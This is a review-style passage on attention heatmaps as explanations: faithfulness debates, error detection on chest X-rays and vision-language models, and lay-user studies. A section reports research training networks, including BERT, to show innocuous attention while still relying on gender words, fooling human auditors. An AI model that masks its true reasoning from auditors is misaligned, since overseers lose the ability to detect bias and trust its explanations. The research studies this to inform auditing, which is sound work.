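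Jain and Wallace first tested whether attention weights ranked words in the same order as two other measures of importance, the gradient and the change in the output when they removed a word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, and the correlation with word removal was about 0.3. The other two measures generally agreed much better with each other than with attention. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, however, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.65. This suggests that the disagreement arises largely because the network mixes information between words before it applies attention.

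Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the network had put heavy weight on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave essentially the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found similar alternative weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few telltale words determine a positive diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the output. They argued that if two very different heatmaps fit the same prediction, neither can be said to show why the network made it.

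Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, using values that no trained network had produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations. When a network reduces a review of 179 words to a single number, many weightings will give the same result.

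They proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets, performance barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, measured by F1, a score that combines precision and recall). Attention was doing little there, so altering it could prove little. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For short film reviews it stayed fairly stable. For negative diabetes cases it varied a lot even without any tampering.
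- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained whole networks to match the original predictions while moving attention as far away as possible. This worked, though the attention moved less than in Jain and Wallace's experiment. When they gave these altered weights to the simpler network, it usually did much worse, scoring 0.503 on diabetes.

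The third test provides the best evidence in favour of attention, since weights that help a different network must contain some general information about which words matter, but it does not show that the original network relied on those words in a particular case. The fourth test partly supports Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say it is a reason for caution for anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

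Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers want only a plausible account of a decision and don't object if other accounts exist. An operator deciding whether to overrule an AI needs more than a plausible account. If the network would have called the review negative whether its attention was on "waste" or "was", the highlighted "waste" is weak evidence that it understood the review. Attention is better treated as a hint. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that attention predicts a word's importance, but only noisily.

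The dispute was mainly about recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in most uses. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies largely dealt with models that classify text rather than generate it. Designers still use attention as an explanation, sometimes with more care. *Explainable Statute Prediction* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences with the highest attention. The paper cites both sides of the dispute and checks the highlights by removing those sentences to see whether the predictions change.

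### Training a model to show innocuous attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to hide their usual attention as a test. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a dishonest developer could do the same to fool an auditor. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

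R = −λ log(1 − s)

Here s is the share of attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when s is 0 and grows without limit as s approaches 1. The formula penalizes only attention to the forbidden words, so it does not stop the network from using them.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. An ordinary recurrent network put 50.3% of its attention on gendered words and was right 96.4% of the time. With the penalty for attending to those words, the share fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network trained without any gendered words reached only 93.3%, so the penalized network was evidently still using them.

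The method also worked on BERT, a transformer. In a second task, the network had to identify a person's gender from a biography. BERT was right 99.9% of the time with less than 0.001% of its attention on the pronouns, but at most 72.8% of the time when the pronouns were missing. The researchers penalised whichever head gave the pronouns the most attention, so checking each head separately would not have revealed BERT's reliance on them either.

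Training produced two ways around the penalty. In the recurrent network, information about a pronoun leaked into neighbouring positions before the attention layer, so the network stayed more than 99% accurate even when its remaining attention on pronouns was set to zero. A simpler network without this leak learned larger numbers to represent the forbidden words, so even a tiny attention weight on them had a large effect. Ordinary networks also mix information between positions and multiply weights by values of different sizes, so their attention can mislead even when no developer intends it to.

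Pruthi and colleagues then showed the highlighted biographies to three graduate students who did not know about the project. The students reviewed 50 predictions per network and said whether gender had influenced each one. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions shown with the ordinary network's attention and for none of those shown with the manipulated attention. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions. The manipulated highlights scored 2.67, close to the originals' 3.00. Attention altered by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because it usually fell on a single uninformative word.

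Three people are too few to estimate how often such a display would fool an auditor, but the experiment shows how it can. The manipulated highlights were convincing because they still marked relevant words such as "medicine" and left out only those that would have revealed the bias. An auditor who replaced "Ms." with "Mr." and ran the network again would have been more likely to catch the bias than one who studied the highlights.

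### Attention and attribution in current models

Recent work has moved to vision-language models, where a heatmap seems a natural way to show which part of the image an answer came from. The results for attention are mixed. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares several displays on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. For questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers greyed out the one-eighth of the image that each display ranked highest and asked each question again. The table shows how often the answer changed for questions about text in photographs and for questions about objects and their relations.

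| Display that chose the region | Text questions | Object questions |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevancy | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, combined over layers | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On the object questions, deleting the region with the most attention did no more damage than deleting a random one. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention weight even though they are irrelevant to the question. The weights must add up to one, so a head has to distribute all of its weight even when it uses nothing from the image.

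The best-performing method in the table is the researchers' own and uses neither attention nor gradients. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip separately and asks whether the object is there. Multiplying the probability of "yes" for a row by the probability for a column gives the value of the cell where they cross. A map of 64 cells therefore takes only 16 questions, and the method also works on closed models such as GPT-6-sol, whose weights users cannot see. If two objects in different rows and columns match the question, however, the multiplication also highlights the two empty areas where one object's rows cross the other's columns. Even with this method, deleting the highlighted regions left almost half of the correct answers unchanged.

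Other studies have found that attention marks regions that matter to the model's answers. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention in three model families, and accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points. How sharply the attention was focused barely predicted whether an answer was right, but that is a separate question from faithfulness. The drop in accuracy was far larger in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026). Masking the regions marked by the attention of its visual grounder, a component that finds relevant parts of the image, cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions cut it to 77.7%.

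These figures are not directly comparable because the models, questions and amounts of masking differ. The last result is probably due largely to a component built to locate evidence and to a benchmark of questions about small details, where covering the detail removes the answer. The studies suggest that attention can be faithful in some models, layers and tasks and close to useless in others. Designers who want to show attention to operators would need to run a deletion test on their own system, with the kind of case those operators will see.

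Faithful displays may also be hard to read. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured how much individual image tokens affected the output of several vision-language models. The tokens with a large effect did not consistently lie on the object that the question was about, possibly because the image-processing layers had already moved information about the object to other positions. A faithful heatmap of those tokens might mark a patch of background, and an operator would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the object.

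This complicates another of *AnswerMap*'s tests, which asked the model to point at an object and scored each display by whether it was bright at that spot. Attention scored worse than chance on Qwen3-VL-4B but better than chance on a larger version of the same model. The test measures readability as well as faithfulness, because a display scores well for marking the object, as a person would expect, and would score badly for correctly marking influential tokens elsewhere.

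Better scores on such tests do not guarantee a more useful display. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, Müller reports that automated measures of fidelity typically diverge from results with people using the heatmaps. This may be partly because heatmaps, as Müller points out, don't show what an AI does with the information they highlight. For example, a drowsiness detector whose heatmap correctly marks the eyelids may still have mistaken open eyes for closed ones.

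## Whether looking in the right place means the AI is right

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may not help an operator decide whether to accept an answer. It can help only if heatmaps look different when the AI is right than when it is wrong. A display's diagnostic value is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Bayes' rule, which gives how much evidence should change a probability, can quantify this value.

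Suppose that an AI is right 80% of the time and that an operator can sort its heatmaps into sensible ones, which mark the part of the image an expert would examine, and odd ones. If s is the share of right answers that come with a sensible heatmap and t is the share of wrong answers that do, then

P(right | sensible) = 0.8s / (0.8s + 0.2t)

If an AI is right 80% of the time, and its heatmap looks sensible in 90% of the cases it gets right and 85% of the cases it gets wrong, then a sensible heatmap raises the chance that the AI is right only to about 81% (0.72 / 0.89), so the operator learns almost nothing from seeing one. If the heatmap looks sensible in only 30% of the cases the AI gets wrong, the chance rises to about 92% (0.72 / 0.78).

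| | Weak display | Strong display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a sensible heatmap | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers with a sensible heatmap | 85% | 30% |
| Chance that an answer with a sensible heatmap is right | 81% | 92% |
| Chance that an answer with an odd heatmap is right | 73% | 36% |
| Correct decisions per 100 if the operator rejects answers with odd heatmaps | 75 | 86 |

The odd heatmaps matter most because an operator who knows the AI is usually right would accept the other answers anyway. With the weak display, even an answer with an odd heatmap is right 73% of the time, so the operator should still accept it. An operator who accepts every answer makes 80 correct decisions out of 100. If each decision has two options, rejecting the answers with odd heatmaps gives 75 correct decisions with the weak display and 86 with the strong one.

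Testing whether a heatmap's focus indicates a correct answer requires heatmaps for both right and wrong answers. In the evaluation of *PulmoX-Net*, a network that classifies chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from X-rays the network had classified correctly and judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. If 93% of the heatmaps for its wrong answers also focused there, the focus would not help a clinician decide whether to believe the network.

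### How heatmaps compare with radiologists

Chest X-rays suit this question because radiologists can outline where a disease appears. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays to set a human benchmark. A heatmap scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions.

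These comparisons covered only cases in which the condition was present and the network had detected it, which means many of the misplaced heatmaps accompanied right answers. The network was very good at detecting support devices, yet the heatmap's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the network or the heatmap method causes such misses. In either case, an operator who rejected the answer whenever the heatmap missed would lose many correct detections. If the user needs the location, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) recommends networks trained to find it, which outperformed all eight heatmap methods tested.

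A heatmap can also score a hit just because a disease, such as an enlarged heart, usually appears in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested for this by drawing a box around the area each heatmap marked and then moving it, for instance to the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position scored perfectly on a lenient measure of overlap. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the moved boxes on two to four of seven findings in one dataset and on two of eight in another, while three radiologists beat them on four to seven. Typical position also explains much of where experts look. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), each radiologist's gaze resembled the other radiologists' average gaze only slightly more than it resembled a general tendency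 to look at the centre.

These hit rates can't show how often wrong answers come with a sensible heatmap. When a network reports a disease that isn't there, radiologists have nothing to outline, so a study of errors needs another way to judge whether the heatmap is in a sensible place.

### Testing heatmaps as error detectors

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps could warn of individual errors. They trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed one particular finding, such as a collapsed lung. A model flagged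 a finding when its score passed a threshold chosen on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

The researchers measured the location of each heatmap by its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the heatmap's total that falls in the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, E is 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the image gives an E of 1. Enrichment is a lenient test because the chest region is a single outline around the lungs and heart, so a heatmap that marks the wrong lung can still score well.

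Chapagai and colleagues tested whether enrichment separated right flags from wrong ones using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right flag has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. They compared enrichment with the decision margin, a simple measure of confidence equal to the distance between the model's score and the threshold.

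| AUROC for detecting wrong flags | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Convolutional network, margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Transformer, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

At the training hospital, enrichment identified errors about as well as chance. The convolutional network's heatmaps were concentrated on the chest at every site, with a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong flags. The margin identified errors only modestly well, but it did better than enrichment in every comparison.

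Adding enrichment to confidence improved error detection little, if at all. The researchers built an error detector from the margin and from how well the model's answers agreed on an X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without, and tested both versions on the remaining patients and at the other sites. The results rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011 from enrichment for either model at any site.

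In Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUROC of the convolutional network's error detector by 0.023. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps had been wrong slightly more often, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a weak sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated heatmaps were associated with correct flags. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction of this relationship but produced no clear gain.

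Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of cases. Within a single finding, enrichment predicted correctness little better than chance at both hospitals, with a median AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. If a model's heatmaps are concentrated for one disease and diffuse for another, and the model is right more often about the first, concentration will appear to predict correctness even though it doesn't within either disease. At a hospital where the model is right more often about the second disease, the relation reverses. The labels may also have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some flags counted as wrong there were probably right, whereas radiologists agreed on the labels at the other sites.

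Enrichment worked best for the convolutional network in Hanoi, but even there the margin was more useful. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's flags were false. Keeping the half with the largest margins cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50.3%. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share of false flags from 63.6% to 64.8%. A hospital that filtered flags by enrichment would not know in advance which result to expect.

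Enrichment was more informative about diseases that the convolutional network missed. The network's heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest for these diseases than for diseases that were absent. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these as near misses, in which strong evidence fell just short of the threshold, something the margin already captures. Enrichment did help detectors refitted with local labels find missed diseases somewhat better in three cases, raising AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to get that benefit, and the researchers think it would do better to use them to adjust the thresholds.

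### Why wrong answers come with sensible heatmaps

For some networks, the link between heatmap and answer is exact. The convolutional network in this study averages each of its final feature maps over the whole image and then adds up the averages with fixed weights. A class activation map, the simpler method to which Grad-CAM reduces in such networks, applies the same weights to each cell before averaging:

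M<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

Averaging this map over its Z cells and adding a constant b gives back the class score:

y = b + (1/Z) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>

Suppose a map has four cells with the values 6, 2, 1 and −1. Their average is 2, so the score is 2 plus the constant. The same four values in any other order give the same score. The map is therefore a rearrangement of the evidence already in the score and not a second opinion on it. (Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, so the equation holds only for the full map.)

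The heatmap still adds information, because it shows where the evidence lies and the score does not. For flagged findings, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so it contained separate information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was right. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the disease, and this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. For example, if a network mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumour, the heatmap will mark the shadow, which is in a place where a tumour could well have been. The transformer has no such averaging step, but its results were similar, including with two other heatmap methods.

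Vision-language models can also find the right place and give the wrong answer. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, asked four such models questions about text in photographs. In most layers, the models attended more to the region containing the answer than to same-sized regions on average, and this attention was about equally strong whether they answered correctly or not. The models often had trouble reading small details. One model, LLaVA-1.5, answered 39% of the questions about the smallest text correctly, and 70% when the researchers also gave it an enlarged crop of the region containing the answer.

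In other cases, the model's expectations seem to override what is in the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a model that attended to the legs of a three-legged animal and still gave the wrong number. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that, in several model families, the deeper layers favoured the relevant evidence even when the answer was wrong. In errors that *ConFoThinking* (2026) examined, however, the middle layers still concentrated on the correct region, but attention in the late layers could drift away from it.

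Mann and colleagues tested whether a computer could detect errors from attention even if people could not. A classifier trained on summary measures, such as how spread out the attention was, identified wrong answers with 52% to 55% accuracy, close to chance. A more elaborate classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of a single model reached an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 for one that used the model's internal activations. Attention therefore contains some information about errors, but probably not in a form people could read from a heatmap. The models were small, and the tests measured the shape of the attention, not whether it fell on the right object.

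*Attention in Reasoning* (2022), by contrast, found that models that attended to the right objects generally reasoned better. However, some models guessed correctly from patterns in the questions while attending to the wrong objects, and others attended to reasonable objects but missed one that the answer depended on. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' if models tend to make different mistakes on different tasks. An attention display could help operators catch errors when a model usually fails by overlooking the relevant object, but if the model usually finds the object and misreads it, the heatmap will look sensible whether the answer is right or wrong.

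### When location reveals a fault

The strongest argument for heatmaps is that they can expose models that rely on something irrelevant. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard test. Its heatmaps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A second network had similarly high accuracy, so accuracy scores alone would not have distinguished the two, but its heatmaps marked the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it.

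Medical images can mislead AI in similar ways. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 detector on top of an existing model of medical images. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, but on X-rays from the more varied of its two sources, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of patients who did not have it. Heatmaps showed that the underlying model treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because they contained similar written annotations. This explained the false alarms, and the researchers could discover the problem without knowing which source an X-ray came from.

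In these examples the heatmap revealed a fault in the model, but the fault didn't always produce a wrong answer. On the standard test, heat on the source tag usually accompanied a correct answer, because the tags appeared mainly on horse photographs. An operator who rejected those answers would have made more mistakes. On the tagged Ferrari image, the same heat accompanied a wrong answer. How well a heatmap helps an operator spot wrong answers therefore depends on the cases the operator will see as well as on the model. A developer who finds the fault can repair or withdraw the model before it misclassifies such images in use, even if most of its test answers were right.

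It is less clear how easily people would notice such faults. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that in extreme cases a single image is enough to reveal the fault, such as when the heatmap centres on a copyright tag. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a network that recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding at the edges of the photographs. They missed this when inspecting heatmaps by hand, and discovered it only when software grouped the heatmaps of the whole dataset by similarity. An operator who sees one heatmap at a time does not have that overview of the dataset.

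The faults may also be easier to see in demonstrations than in practice. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) compared average heatmaps for right and wrong predictions. The heatmaps differed clearly on synthetic images but showed no obvious pattern on real X-rays. Similarly, Müller suggests that heatmaps did not help people deal with wrong predictions in three user studies because they looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions.

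Chapagai and colleagues' results do not rule out such faults. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had heatmaps less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be, so the study included few obvious cases of a heatmap marking something outside the body. Enrichment would also miss a heatmap focused on a written annotation that overlapped the chest. The researchers tested only this measure of location, and others might work better.

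No person read the heatmaps in that study either. A radiologist could notice that a heatmap marks the left lung when the fluid is in the right one, a difference that enrichment doesn't measure. A radiologist could also treat the bright area as a suggestion of where to look, then judge the X-ray itself. The heatmap could then help even if it looked the same for correct and incorrect answers, because the diagnostic information would come from the X-ray. But a radiologist could also do worse than the automated detector by taking a bright spot in the lung as confirmation of a finding in which the model had little confidence.

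## How lay users respond to attention heatmaps

Most experiments on heatmaps have tested lay users, who often lack the experience to judge an image for themselves when they doubt the heatmap, as a radiologist can with an X-ray. Müller's review, based on a literature search in February 2024, covers 68 studies of how heatmaps affect people's performance with an AI that classifies images or does related tasks. It leaves out studies that recorded only trust or satisfaction. At least 42 of the 68 recruited laypeople, mostly through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 11 more that did not describe their participants probably did too. Six tested experts in the subject of the images (such as doctors), four tested AI experts, and five tested people with a technical background.

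Forty-seven studies included a comparison condition without explanations. Of these, 55.3% reported some benefit from heatmaps, 70.2% reported no detectable difference on some measure, and 29.8% reported some harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. A study of experienced chess players counts as both a benefit and a harm, because one kind of heatmap improved their choice of moves and two other kinds made it worse.

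These figures count studies and don't measure the size of the effects. A study in which heatmaps helped a great deal overall but did slight harm in one condition counts equally toward the benefits and the harms. The null effects also need careful interpretation, because only 36 of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The totals are therefore less informative than the conditions under which heatmaps helped.

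### Judging the AI and judging the image

Müller found that the effect of heatmaps depended heavily on the task. Heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was wrong in tasks that focused people on the AI, such as predicting its answer or looking for a bias, but mostly when the AI was right in tasks that focused people on the image, which they classified themselves with the AI's help.

The first result may occur because people assume that what is easy for them is easy for an AI. A heatmap centred on the wrong thing can correct that assumption, but there is nothing to correct when the AI is right. In tasks about the image, the heatmap points people to useful details. In one study, people who saw heatmaps as part of their feedback while learning to tell apart similar categories, such as butterfly species, classified more accurately in a later test. This helps only if the details the heatmap marks support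 the right answer.

The evidence that heatmaps help people with tasks about images is thinner than the evidence that they help with tasks about the AI. To support the claim that heatmaps help when the AI is right, Müller cites one study of medical experts and four in which novices learned from the AI's correct classifications. In two of those four, participants had to predict the AI's answer, which Müller elsewhere treats as a task about the AI. For ordinary image classification, Müller found no convincing evidence of a benefit. Two studies reported gains, but only compared with random guessing or randomly chosen image regions. In one of them, the possible answers had names such as "class 1", so participants had only the heatmaps to go on.

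When heatmaps help people only if the AI is wrong, the benefit may also come partly from making people more suspicious of the AI's answers in general. In the studies that found this benefit, heatmaps either had no effect on people's judgments when the AI was right or made those judgments worse. Suppose that people recognise 90% of right answers as right and 30% of wrong answers as wrong without heatmaps, and that the figures are 80% and 50% with them. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, heatmaps raise people's accuracy from 60% to 65%. If only a fifth are wrong, heatmaps lower it from 78% to 74%. An experiment in which the AI is often wrong could therefore show a benefit that operators of a more accurate system would not get.

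An operator's decision to accept or reject an answer falls somewhere between the two kinds of task, because the operator must judge both the AI and the image. Müller acknowledges that the line between them is thin. The review classes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected the AI's answer as a task about the AI, but it classes another, in which people said whether the AI's label was correct, as a task about the image. Either half of the pattern may therefore not hold for operators.

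### Finding a biased model

Heatmaps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias, such as a classifier's reliance on the background of a photograph. Müller describes two studies by Adebayo and others in which participants rated how strongly they would recommend selling an image classifier. Those who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier and more likely to recommend one that worked normally. If the heatmaps had only made people more suspicious, both ratings would have fallen, so they must have helped people tell the classifiers apart.

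Three experiments by Colin and others help explain why this use works. In each, participants had to predict the answers of a different AI. One was biased and relied on the background of the image, one correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, and one often confused two similar species of fox. Heatmaps helped participants with the biased AI and the leaves but not with the foxes. A heatmap shows location, so it can directly reveal that an AI relies on the background. The confusion between foxes didn't depend on location, so the heatmaps looked almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

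Lay users also need less expertise to look for bias than to check an individual answer. For example, someone who can't identify a plant can still tell that a highlighted caption isn't part of it.

Participants in the Adebayo studies still did not fully reject the biased classifier. In one of the two studies, heatmaps helped when the classifier had learned a misleading association, but not when its training data had wrong labels, its weights had been reset or the images were unlike its training data. In those three cases, people tended to ignore the heatmaps and judge by the AI's answers. In another study, people could not always tell from heatmaps whether a classifier was using the picture or its caption. In a test of whether people could discover that an AI relied on an irrelevant feature of the data, the heatmap method Grad-CAM helped, but people using another method, Integrated Gradients,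 did no better than chance.

Interviews with AI developers also support this use. The developers described using heatmaps to form and test ideas about which features a model relied on. But when a few examples suggested a problem, some didn't check whether it affected the whole dataset. An operator who sees a few odd heatmaps could make the same mistake and dismiss a system that is usually right.

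### Heatmaps that people can and cannot interpret

The drowsiness experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues tested whether it matters how interpretable a heatmap is to people. In a companion task, an AI screened computer-generated pictures of bodies for obesity. For each task, the researchers trained one network to produce interpretable heatmaps and another to produce less interpretable ones. They had noticed that networks tended to pick up marginal details, so they removed the backgrounds from the training images for the networks meant to be interpretable. The interpretable drowsiness network also started from weights already trained to recognise faces.

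The researchers then checked that people saw the difference. They recruited 200 participants and excluded 71 who failed attention checks. The remaining 129 each rated 100 heatmaps from 1 to 5 for how well they could interpret how the AI had reached its answer. The researchers then selected the 50 best-rated heatmaps from each interpretable network and the 50 worst-rated from each of the other networks. The difference in ratings was significant for both the obesity and drowsiness tasks, and larger for drowsiness. Participants also classified the images themselves, and found drowsiness much harder to judge than obesity.

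The main experiment used data from 209 people. Each saw interpretable heatmaps, less interpretable ones or none, and some also saw a line stating the AI's purpose. One group accepted or rejected the AI's answers. Another decided whether to classify each picture themselves or leave it to the AI. This group saw the AI's answer and heatmap only after handing over the task, so the heatmap could shape their general view of the AI but not their decision about that picture.

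The results were clearest among people who accepted or rejected answers in the drowsiness task. Displaying heatmaps lowered both their cognitive trust and their emotional trust, which is how secure and comfortable people feel with the AI. Both kinds of trust were higher when the heatmaps were more interpretable. Heatmaps had no such effect on people who accepted or rejected answers in the obesity task. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that participants could easily see whether the AI was right in the obesity task, but looked to the heatmap for a justification in the harder drowsiness task. Among people who delegated, heatmaps affected only emotional trust, and the paper is inconsistent about which task showed this effect.

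The finding that just showing a heatmap lowers trust is easy to misread. The statistical model included one variable for whether people saw heatmaps and another for how interpretable these were, which was set to 0 for people who saw none. Other things being equal, the difference that a heatmap makes to trust is therefore

Change in trust = a + b × interpretability

where a is negative and b is positive. With invented values of a = −2 and b = 0.6, a heatmap rated 2 would lower trust by 0.8 and one rated 4 would raise it by 0.4. The negative effect of display by itself, a, describes a heatmap with a rating of 0, which did not exist because the scale started at 1. The result means that a poor heatmap can be worse for trust than none, but not that every heatmap lowers trust.

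The evidence is also weaker than it appears from the number of participants. The design had 24 combinations of conditions, with fewer than nine people in each on average. The analysis treated each participant's five sets of ratings as separate data points, although ratings from the same person are likely to be similar.

The trust ratings also don't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Higher trust was not obviously an improvement, since people were better at the tasks than the AI. The less interpretable heatmaps came from networks trained without the safeguard against marginal details, so people may have had good reason to trust those networks less.

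A later study by the same group, *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), measured task performance as well as trust. In a simple visual task, showing the AI's result alone raised both, while in a complex task both rose when the result was shown with highly interpretable heatmaps. This fits the idea that people use heatmaps mainly when they can't easily check the answer themselves.

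The group also tried adding pointing to heatmaps, including a robot's gesture in *Empirical investigation of how robot's pointing gesture influences trust* (2023). Müller reports that in another of these experiments, *Experimental investigation of human acceptance of AI suggestions* (2023), an extended heatmap made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Well-placed, interpretable heatmaps could have the same effect. The review's table still lists the extended display as superior to plain heatmaps, so a display can count as better there without helping people rely on the AI more appropriately.

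### Experiments with right and wrong answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether 320 lay users could tell an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Users saw a photograph, the AI's label and a confidence score, and said whether the label was correct. About half judged images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of objects and animals, and the others judged dog breeds. Before each question, everyone saw a short definition of the label and three example photographs.

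One group of users received nothing further. A second saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third saw a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most increase the AI's confidence in its label. A fourth saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs from the predicted category that the classifier treated as most similar to the image. The AI was right on only a third of the images. It made ordinary mistakes on some of the rest, and the researchers had subtly altered the others to fool it. The table shows the users' mean accuracy.

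| Shown with the AI's label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another, and similar photographs worked better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, users who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or similar photographs did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score, while Grad-CAM made no significant difference.

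Users did about as well with the heatmap of the most noticeable object as with Grad-CAM, even though the former contained no information about the classifier. The Grad-CAM heatmaps therefore probably gave them little insight into how the AI had reached its answer. A heatmap's overlap with the labelled object, a common automatic test of quality, also correlated poorly with users' accuracy.

Heatmaps looked better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and estimated accuracy for ordinary images in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, where the classifier is right about 73% of the time, users reached 84.8% accuracy with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% when they also saw a heatmap. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level reached 80.8%, so human and AI together did better than the rule, and about half of that gain came with the heatmaps.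 On dog breeds, however, people did worse than the rule with or without heatmaps, at 76.5% against 81.1%.

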